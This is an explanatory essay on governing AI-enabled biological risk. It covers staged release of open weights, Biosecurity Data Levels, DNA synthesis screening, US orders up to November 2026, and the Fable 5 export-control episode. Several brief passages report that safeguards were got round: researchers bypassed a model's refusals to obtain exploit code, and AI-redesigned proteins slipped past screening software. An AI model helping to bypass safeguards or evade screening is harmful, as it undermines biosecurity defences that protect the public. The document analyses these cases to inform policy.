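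The 57 tools came from 24 countries, so no single government could regulate them all. Governments also can't easily identify the dangerous ones by how much computing was used to train them. Some rules for chatbots apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing, but many biological tools need little, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions whether computing predicts how dangerous such a tool is. RAND is building a public observatory to track new tools and a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own. The calculator could help a small laboratory that has no biosecurity specialist, if the laboratory chooses to use it.

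### Staged release and testing

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on evidence that it is safe. A developer could first offer access to the model only on its own computers, then give the weights to selected institutions, and publish them later if no serious problem appeared.

During the first stage, the developer can monitor use and withdraw the model, while most people already benefit from it. Those who need privacy or want to modify the model have to wait. But a trial period without serious misuse is only weak evidence of safety. If a model would lead to one serious misuse a year on average, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none in six months. People who intend harm may also wait for the weights, which they can use unobserved. The delay is more useful for letting specialists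 test the model and for preparing other defences.

Testing before release matters more for open weights than for closed ones, but few developers do it well. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four testing practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was tested using all four, and most using none. A developer that follows none of these practices might still run other tests, but is unlikely to know what an attacker could do with a modified version of its model.

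Even a thorough test can only cover methods known at the time, and someone may later find a better way to train the model or connect it to a stronger biological tool. A developer could allow for this by publishing the weights only if the modified model scores well below the danger threshold. This margin would keep some harmless models closed, so it should be widest for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic and narrow or absent elsewhere.

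Common standards would help, because at present one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals is easier than teaching it something it never learned, so a developer can try to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of training. The developer can also weaken such knowledge before publishing the weights. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open weights, lists this as a measure that may work but cautions that experts know little about how well different safeguards perform.

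One difficulty with general-purpose models is that they can use information left out of their training if a user supplies it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when a user gave it a text containing the answer. No current method of making safeguards hard to remove prevents this.

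The experiment may make the safeguard look weaker than it is in practice, because somebody had to find the right text first, and people who know a subject are better at searching for it. The same may also be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the knowledge would help a beginner less than one that has it, even with a search engine. Apparently nobody has tested this in large models on realistic tasks. The test would be worth running because, if the difference is large, developers could remove a narrow body of knowledge with little loss to other users.

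Guerra wants safeguards that nobody can remove, but she doubts that researchers will ever achieve them. Leaving out data is more realistic, and it may be enough to stop a person with few resources. RAND (2026), in announcing its nine-part defence strategy, similarly says that cutting off information and materials may disrupt a lone individual, but that perhaps only higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught would deter a well-funded group or state.

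### Biosecurity Data Levels

Leaving sensitive data out of a model's training achieves little if anyone can download the same data and add them back, as happened with Evo 2. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting the data themselves. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the idea to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of early genetic engineering.

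The proposal sorts biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels 0 to 4. They are named after laboratory biosafety levels but measure how much the data could add to an AI model's dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic virus would spread more easily. Access rules become stricter as the level rises, but most data would remain open. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares it to the handling of sensitive health records.

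Controlling access to data may work better than controlling access to computing. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, explains that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. If a dangerous ability depends on measurements that take a skilled laboratory years to produce, someone without them cannot easily train a model to have that ability. Restricting a few such datasets would affect far fewer scientists than filtering out questions about virology.

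The levels would help least with data that are already public, which nobody can recall. They would work best for data from new experiments, if funders or journals asked for a classification before publication. AI may also make the levels less useful over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that advanced models may help people approximate restricted tools from public sources or restore abilities that developers had filtered out. The Forum represents large AI companies, which might prefer rules on data to rules on their models, but the Evo 2 result gives the warning some support.

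### Hosting a tool instead of publishing it

A laboratory can also keep a biological tool on its own computers and let other scientists use it remotely. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users as a tool's risk increases. A low-risk tool could stay open to everyone, while only vetted scientists could use a high-risk one. The laboratory could also see how people used the tool.

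Hosting is harder for a university than for OpenAI. A research group would have to pay for computers, review applications and keep the service running after the students who built it had left. It might also get less academic credit for hosting the tool than for publishing it. A public research body could host risky tools for many universities and do the vetting once. Guerra points to an existing system in human genetics, where scientists can apply to use genome data that privacy rules keep off the open internet.

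### The case against closing anything

Open-science advocates worry most about emergencies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a blogger who otherwise praises the data levels and NTI's framework, suggests the levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Scientists were studying how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. The results helped them understand new variants but could also teach a model to design them.

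The worry about delay is justified, because if cases double every week, they quadruple during a two-week wait for approval. But waiting for one dataset would not delay the whole response by the same amount, and approving laboratories before an outbreak could avoid much of the wait. Those in charge could also lower a dataset's level once the virus was spreading widely, since keeping the data from attackers would then achieve less. A proposal for data levels should include these emergency rules from the start.

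Another objection is that restrictions concentrate power. Teran, in an article for NTI, observes that companies are already building closed datasets, which could leave a few well-funded organisations in control of the strongest biological models and make it harder for outsiders to see what those models can do. Data levels would make this worse if only large companies could meet the requirements. Free access for approved public laboratories, including those in poorer countries, would reduce the problem. Companies could also be required to follow the same rules for data they produce themselves.

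Some advocates also argue that restriction is futile, since a developer in another country will publish whatever a careful one withholds. This is a good argument when a comparable model is already public. It is weaker when the rival's release is only predicted, because developers who all expect others to publish can end up publishing for that reason. It is weakest for data, because a rival can train another model in months but may need years of laboratory work to reproduce an unpublished experiment.

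## How much can be controlled outside the AI model?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals still has only information. To make a biological weapon, they also need genetic material, equipment and somewhere to work. If they make one, doctors and health officials can still limit the harm. Controls at these points apply whichever model an attacker used, and even if they used none.

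Controls outside the AI model also leave AI research largely free. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that checking orders for synthetic DNA places little burden on AI developers, because the work falls mainly on the companies that make the DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make such checks compulsory. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories consider screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA companies signed too.

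The table extends the earlier invented example, in which attacks would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 1,400 with an unrestricted model.

| Measures in place | Expected deaths a year | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | – |
| A model safeguard that stops 70% of the danger AI adds | 1,120 | 280 |
| A material control that stops 30% of all attacks | 980 | 420 |
| Both | 784 | 616 |

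The material control stops a smaller share but averts more deaths, because it also stops people who would have managed without AI. If two thirds of the people the safeguard blocks switch to another model, the safeguard alone averts only 93 deaths, but the material control alone still averts 420. Once the material control is in place, adding the safeguard averts 196 more deaths instead of 280. Good controls elsewhere therefore weaken the case for restricting a model but don't eliminate it. The 30% is a guess, and the real share depends on how many sellers check their orders and how well they do it.

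### What a DNA company checks

A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it from a company that makes it. Jason Gammack, who runs one of these companies, describes how synthesis screening works in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company checks the order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

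Judging a DNA order is easier than judging a question put to a chatbot. A question about growing viruses could come from anybody, while a customer who orders part of a dangerous virus has a name, an address and, if the order is legitimate, a laboratory that can vouch for it. A false alarm also tends only to delay the customer, who can answer the company's questions and still receive her DNA.

The cost of screening to companies is less clear. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls it modest, but Gammack calls screening "operationally costly" and says it delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a sale. Both may be right. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free screening programs, but a company still has to pay staff to investigate whatever the software flags.

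Many gene synthesis companies voluntarily screen orders under a protocol agreed within an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A company that skips the checks can win orders that a careful one delays or refuses, so Gammack and others want the government to regulate the whole industry.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the authors' organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, companies would catch about 72% of dangerous orders placed at random (0.8 × 0.9). But an attacker who knew which companies were careless would order from them, so Joshua and colleagues also want policies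 that leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. That would help, but having every company screen would be safer.

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, so it can miss AI-proposed sequences that resemble nothing on the list. In October 2025 a study in the journal *Science* found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get through the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software's makers had already released fixes when the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The episode suggests that companies can fix known faults quickly, but it is less reassuring about faults nobody has reported, and somebody has to keep paying to look for them. Joshua and colleagues think many screening systems may already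 need further fixes because of what newer AI agents can do.

### US rules from 2024 to November 2026

Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the DNA synthesis industry developed its first screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The US government issued guidance in 2010, but it was voluntary.

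The first rules tied to federal funding came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Under that order, the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. It would require anyone who received federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers' duties were to start on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

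Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that told officials to revise or replace the framework and, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, asked for ways to enforce it. The replacement arrived 15 months late, and in the meantime companies had little idea what to prepare for. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) said on 2 October that within two weeks companies would have to start detecting sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble, although the government had not issued the promised guidance.

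The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. It still applies to people and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, but it gives officials much more power to check on suppliers. The table draws on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
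|---|---|---|
| Who confirms that suppliers screen properly | Mainly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the screening, and the health department lists approved suppliers |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and the screening services, which report directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | Covers their sale | Each machine must also refuse any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

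Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but he finds some key terms vague and thinks the minimum length for screening leaves a gap. He also expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

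That work is a burden on science, and the penalties could add to it. NTI explains that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university with hundreds of federal grants may respond by requiring its own approval for every order, including the vast majority that no one would consider dangerous. The government could limit this by publishing early what counts as a violation and how an institution can show that it acted in good faith.

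### Who the rules leave out

A company or private individual who takes no federal money can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rules for laboratory machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but does not require them to. She also points out that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering any.

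Enforcement depends heavily on NIST, which has to write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test both suppliers and screening services. The policy makes these duties subject to available funding, and Endy is unsure the money will come. A later president could also rewrite the whole policy, as Trump's order rewrote Biden's.

Congress could close the largest gap by law. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a separate House bill and cover every provider, reseller and maker of laboratory machines that sells to US or foreign customers, with binding rules within a year of enactment. California has considered a similar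 requirement, but Gammack thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

American law would not bind a foreign supplier with no American customers. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and wants screening on the agenda of US-China talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt US standards anyway to keep their American customers, and describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The commercial incentive should work well on large exporters, but it will have much less effect on small companies that sell only at home, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

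### RAND's four lines of defence

Screening is one part of a strategy that RAND published in August 2026. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told RAND (2026), in a podcast about the report, that no single measure is bulletproof, so the strategy combines nine of them. It concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, a pandemic with about seven million confirmed deaths. Hindustan Times lists the four lines of defence:

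- restricting access
- screening precursors, the materials that an attacker would need
- detecting misuse
- deterrence and response.

Several mediocre layers can together stop most attempts. If each of the four layers stopped half of all attempts, and their failures were independent, about 6% of attempts would get past all of them.

They may not be independent, however. Guerra divides the dangers of AI in biology into three groups: helping people acquire weapons, helping them get around controls on materials, and designing agents that do not exist in nature. The second group is a problem for the argument for controls outside the model, because those controls may work less well against somebody with a better model. If AI cut the share of attempts stopped from a half to a quarter at two of the four lines, about 14% of attempts would get through, more than twice as many as before. An AI developer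 can help by making its model especially likely to refuse requests for help with getting around controls on materials. Vaccine researchers hardly ever need that kind of help, so the restriction would hinder science very little.

Detection also has basic gaps that have little to do with AI. US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

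### Deterrence by resilience

RAND's strategy mostly tries to stop an attack before it happens. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) give equal attention to the aftermath. They observe that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are spreading abilities that once belonged to state weapons programmes. Governments usually deter enemies by blocking attacks or threatening punishment. They can also deter through resilience, by recovering so well that an attack achieves little.

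The recommendations cover prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Prevention includes synthesis screening and controls on biological data and tools. The section on detection calls for continuous monitoring and uses the failures of the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of existing systems. The recommendations also include a national data foundry, and the chapter on resilience covers stronger supply chains and help for other countries.

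Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. It can deter someone who fears being identified, but the science is still unreliable, as the inconclusive evidence about the 2001 anthrax letters showed. Methods have improved since. However, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that the United States is still not fully ready and that AI could help design agents that evade existing attribution methods.

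Some attackers would not be deterred by any of this. A cult that wants to end the world may not care whether investigators identify it, and a disturbed individual may not know about the country's hospital capacity. Resilience still matters in these cases because it saves lives after an attack.

A rough calculation illustrates the value of early detection. Suppose that cases of a new disease double every week and that a vaccine is ready 100 days after officials notice the outbreak, which is the goal of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). If nothing else slowed the spread, cases would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. Noticing the outbreak a week earlier would halve the number of people infected by the time the vaccine was ready. Even with a vaccine that fast, a country would also need ways to slow the disease in the meantime, such as tests, protective equipment and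 cleaner indoor air.

Spending on vaccines and hospital readiness is useful even if nobody attacks, because natural epidemics require most of the same preparations. Gronvall wants more of it for that reason. A chatbot filter doesn't protect against a virus that spreads from bats to people. Someone who doubts that AI has raised the risk of an attack could therefore support this spending even if they oppose chatbot filters.

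### Putting AI to work for the defence

Several of these defences could use the same AI models that cause the concern. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers vetted developers of defensive tools sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's restricted life sciences model, and help with launching the tools. The company is interested in early detection, epidemic modelling, screening and measures that slow a disease without drugs. Qualified developers from any country can apply.

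Fourth Eon Biosecurity, an early participant, wants to build screening that assesses what a piece of DNA would do, which would address the weakness that AI-designed sequences expose. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with supercomputers and laboratory tests to find possible treatments for new threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to speed up its search for useful enzymes. CEPI, whose Ebola vaccine work is also part of the programme, hopes to get closer to its 100-day goal. The partners have described planned tests, so there are no results yet for judging the model's contribution.

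In October 2026, the United Kingdom announced a larger effort, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats sooner and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. In a text reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the government calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. It will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

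The lab is part of a £165 million national initiative. The other £65 million will fund countermeasures against pathogens, according to Reid (2026) in the Bloomberg story *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, which misprints pounds as euros.

The companies' £200 million is in services rather than cash. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The cost to a company depends on its markup. If it charges £10 for an answer that costs it £4 to produce, a £100 million gift costs it £40 million. Credits are still useful to a laboratory that would have bought the same service, but it can't use them to pay a virologist's salary or buy a freezer.

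When the government announced the lab, it had not yet said who would sit on the scientific advisory committee. Google DeepMind would "look to provide" access to its models, which is weaker than a promise. The government also hoped for charitable donations but did not name a sum. Having committee members who are free to criticise the companies would matter a good deal, because the lab will depend on the companies' models for its research.

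### Chemicals, radioactive sources and nuclear material

Synthesis screening does not stop someone from making a nerve agent or stealing a radioactive source. This is a serious limit because chemical weapons caused nearly all the deaths in Tin and colleagues' database, and Gupta and colleagues found that an AI model helped most clearly with radiological plans. Other controls on materials already cover part of these risks and have operated for decades alongside large industries.

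The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals that most concern its members into three lists, partly by how much civilian industry needs them. Plants that handle more than set amounts must declare their activities, and international inspectors can visit them. Phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War, is on the list with the lightest rules because plastics manufacturers use it in very large quantities. The chemical industry has kept growing under these rules.

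Nuclear power is a similar example. More than 400 reactors produce electricity around the world. Operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and in most countries inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check those accounts against the material on site. Physicists can still publish most of their work and teach it freely.

Both examples are good evidence that a society can control materials without giving up the industry that uses them, but weaker evidence that the same approach would prevent a biological attack. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and it doesn't multiply, whereas an attacker could grow a biological agent from a very small sample with equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory.

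Even in chemistry, lists of controlled chemicals leave out many common industrial ones and may miss new molecules that AI proposes. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack does not show whether the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls work, because they took effect two years later. Replacing medical devices that contain radioactive sources, as many experts want, would remove that material and still let hospitals treat patients.

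### Can defences keep up, and who should pay?

Defences often take years to put in place, while models change in months. The screening policy will apply in full 29 months after Trump's order of May 2025. OpenAI went from o3 to GPT-6 Astra in less time than that. If a closed model's safeguards hold back a dangerous ability for only about a year before an open-weight model catches up, and a defence takes 29 months, there will be well over a year with neither protection in place.

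Defences outside the model don't have to change every time a model does. Stockpiled protective masks work as well against a virus designed with next year's model as against one designed with this year's. Screening software needs frequent changes, but its makers have shown they can fix a fault quickly. Legislation, construction and hiring take the longest, but governments can begin them before anyone knows which model will be dangerous. Until they finish, more of the protection has to come from safeguards on the models.

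Joshua and colleagues admit that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it a lower priority. This admission is unusual for long-time advocates of screening, and it makes their optimism about the next few years more credible. They also write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines laboratories use to make DNA.

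Some people will distrust these programmes because AI companies are helping to pay for protection against a danger that their own products increase. The companies also gain when attention moves to DNA suppliers. Screening puts the burden on somebody else, as ChinaTalk points out, which is a good reason for AI researchers to prefer it and for AI companies to lobby for it. The companies can then present their support for screening as evidence that their models need fewer restrictions.

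A self-interested proposal can still be right. DNA suppliers have asked for the same rules even though they would bear the cost, and the academics Gronvall and Esvelt want stronger protection than the November policy provides. The conflict of interest matters more in deciding who should choose the research and judge its results. A government could ask AI companies for cash instead of credits, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and let an independent body spend it. That body could pay to use a rival's model, hire more biosafety officers, and fund the full-time work on laboratory machines that nobody seems to be doing.

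## How have governments tried to serve both aims?

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered both its benefits and its dangers. The part on CBRN weapons, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make such weapons and how AI might help counter them. The Secretary also had to recommend ways to oversee the training, release and use of risky models. The Secretary of Defense had to commission a study from the National Academies on how AI could both increase and reduce biological risks. This part of the order also led to the 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA.

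The order also required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The general threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10<sup>23</sup>. A common rule of thumb puts the training of the genome model Evo 2 at about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 20 times the biological threshold but 2% of the general one.

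### The Homeland Security report

The Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished a report in late April 2024 and made it public on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. In it, the office warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping hostile people plan and carry out attacks, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

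Officials also described benefits. Axios' *DHS* lists better design of new molecules, higher crop yields, and tools that could trace an attack to its source or check compliance with weapons treaties. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) adds protective equipment and medical countermeasures. But some of the chemical and biological models of the time often failed or made things up, which limited their value to both scientists and attackers.

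The report concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that this was because AI had advanced further in those fields and some models already contained chemical and biological formulas. The Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. Callahan said her office sought the right balance between "the containment of risk and fostering innovation".

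Her office mainly chose narrow targets. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office recommended criteria for keeping the most sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to toxicity, out of public databases. It also suggested checking the identity of customers for high-risk tools, releasing code and model weights more gradually, and naming an official in each biology laboratory to watch the step where digital designs become physical objects. It proposed a "safe harbour" that would let people report a hazard, even one they had created by accident, without fear of prosecution.

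Most chemists and biologists would hardly notice such measures. Another recommendation, that the government test chatbots against thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", involved the difficult decisions. FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve. Nobody had yet chosen a threshold, and the balance Callahan wanted depended largely on making it strict enough to catch attackers without blocking vaccine research.

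Callahan did not ask for new legal powers at first. She thought the government could do a lot with export controls, other existing laws and companies' voluntary promises, though the safe harbour might need legislation. She also wanted Congress to restore the security standards for chemical plants, which had lapsed in 2023. Working on the report had made her more optimistic, partly because making a weapon remains hard even with a good plan. That was reasonable in mid-2024, when the first trials had found that AI gave people little help, but models improved a great deal afterwards. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) points out that the recommendations were not enforceable.

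### What survived the repeal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended the requirement that developers report their largest models, along with the lower reporting threshold for biology models. Evo 2 came out the following month.

Other work continued. The National Academies published their study in March 2025, and the DNA screening framework had a successor by November 2026. Homeland Security's recommendations were never legally binding. Companies and researchers have since developed several similar measures, such as vetted access for scientists and the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, though not necessarily because of the report.

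Biden's administration set up an AI Safety Institute to test AI models inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 Trump's administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting of the tests.

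The administration set out its wider approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan aimed to remove rules that slowed AI development, and it encouraged open-weight models. Its biosecurity section called for recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. CAISI would work with other agencies to test advanced models for national security risks.

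The administration thus kept both testing and DNA screening, which placed little burden on AI developers, and dropped compulsory reporting. This served both aims as long as the largest developers cooperated, but it offered no protection against a developer that refused, and it gave the government no regular way to learn about powerful biological tools.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that requires agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory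 licences or approvals.

The length of the review was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

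A 30-day review of biological risks would leave time for written tests and expert questioning, but not for a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', which took eight weeks. The review would therefore rely mostly on the kinds of evidence that least resemble a real attack.

A 30-day review can delay a release by less than 30 days if developers plan for it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises them to consider building the period into their release schedules. But the 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

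The order does little about biological weapons, because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". The strongest general-purpose models may still qualify, since they tend to be good at both biology and hacking. A specialised tool that excelled at designing viruses but couldn't hack would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

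### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The administration imposed a licence requirement on one company's models ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from both models without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to switch both models off for everyone to comply. Its other models stayed available.

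The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including its own and a Chinese one, could do the same. If so, the bypass added almost no risk.

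Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others agreed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the government to lift the restriction, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction and did not need to.

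The letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, and the Amazon report was about software. No published account gives biology as a reason. Anthropic itself chose Fable 5's limits on biology questions, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had described on launch day.

Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answered those questions, stayed available throughout the suspension, so virologists mainly lost Fable 5's help with programming and other work outside biology. The suspension shows how a government can delay access to a model, but it is poor evidence of how much such a delay harms medicine.

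On 26 June Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

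Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security. Those abilities could include biology, so the promise goes further than the June order.

The government may not have had the legal power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had long treated the remote use of software as outside export controls, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that people who use a chatbot receive only its answers, not the model, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic exported anything. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce backed down.

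Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. It argued that recalling models over one narrow bypass would, if applied to every company, stop nearly all new releases. No safeguard against biological risks is perfect either, so a workable law has to say how serious a failure must be before the government steps in. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that private letters to single companies leave the industry and the public guessing about the threat.

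The episode also made the June order less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer initially limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### Compulsory review with a deadline

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, and to substantially modified versions of them, before release. Reviewers would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally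 release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

That last rule limits needless restriction, because officials cannot hold back a harmless model just by failing to finish their review. But it also makes a harmful release more likely whenever the NSA has too few reviewers, since a dangerous model could be released unexamined.

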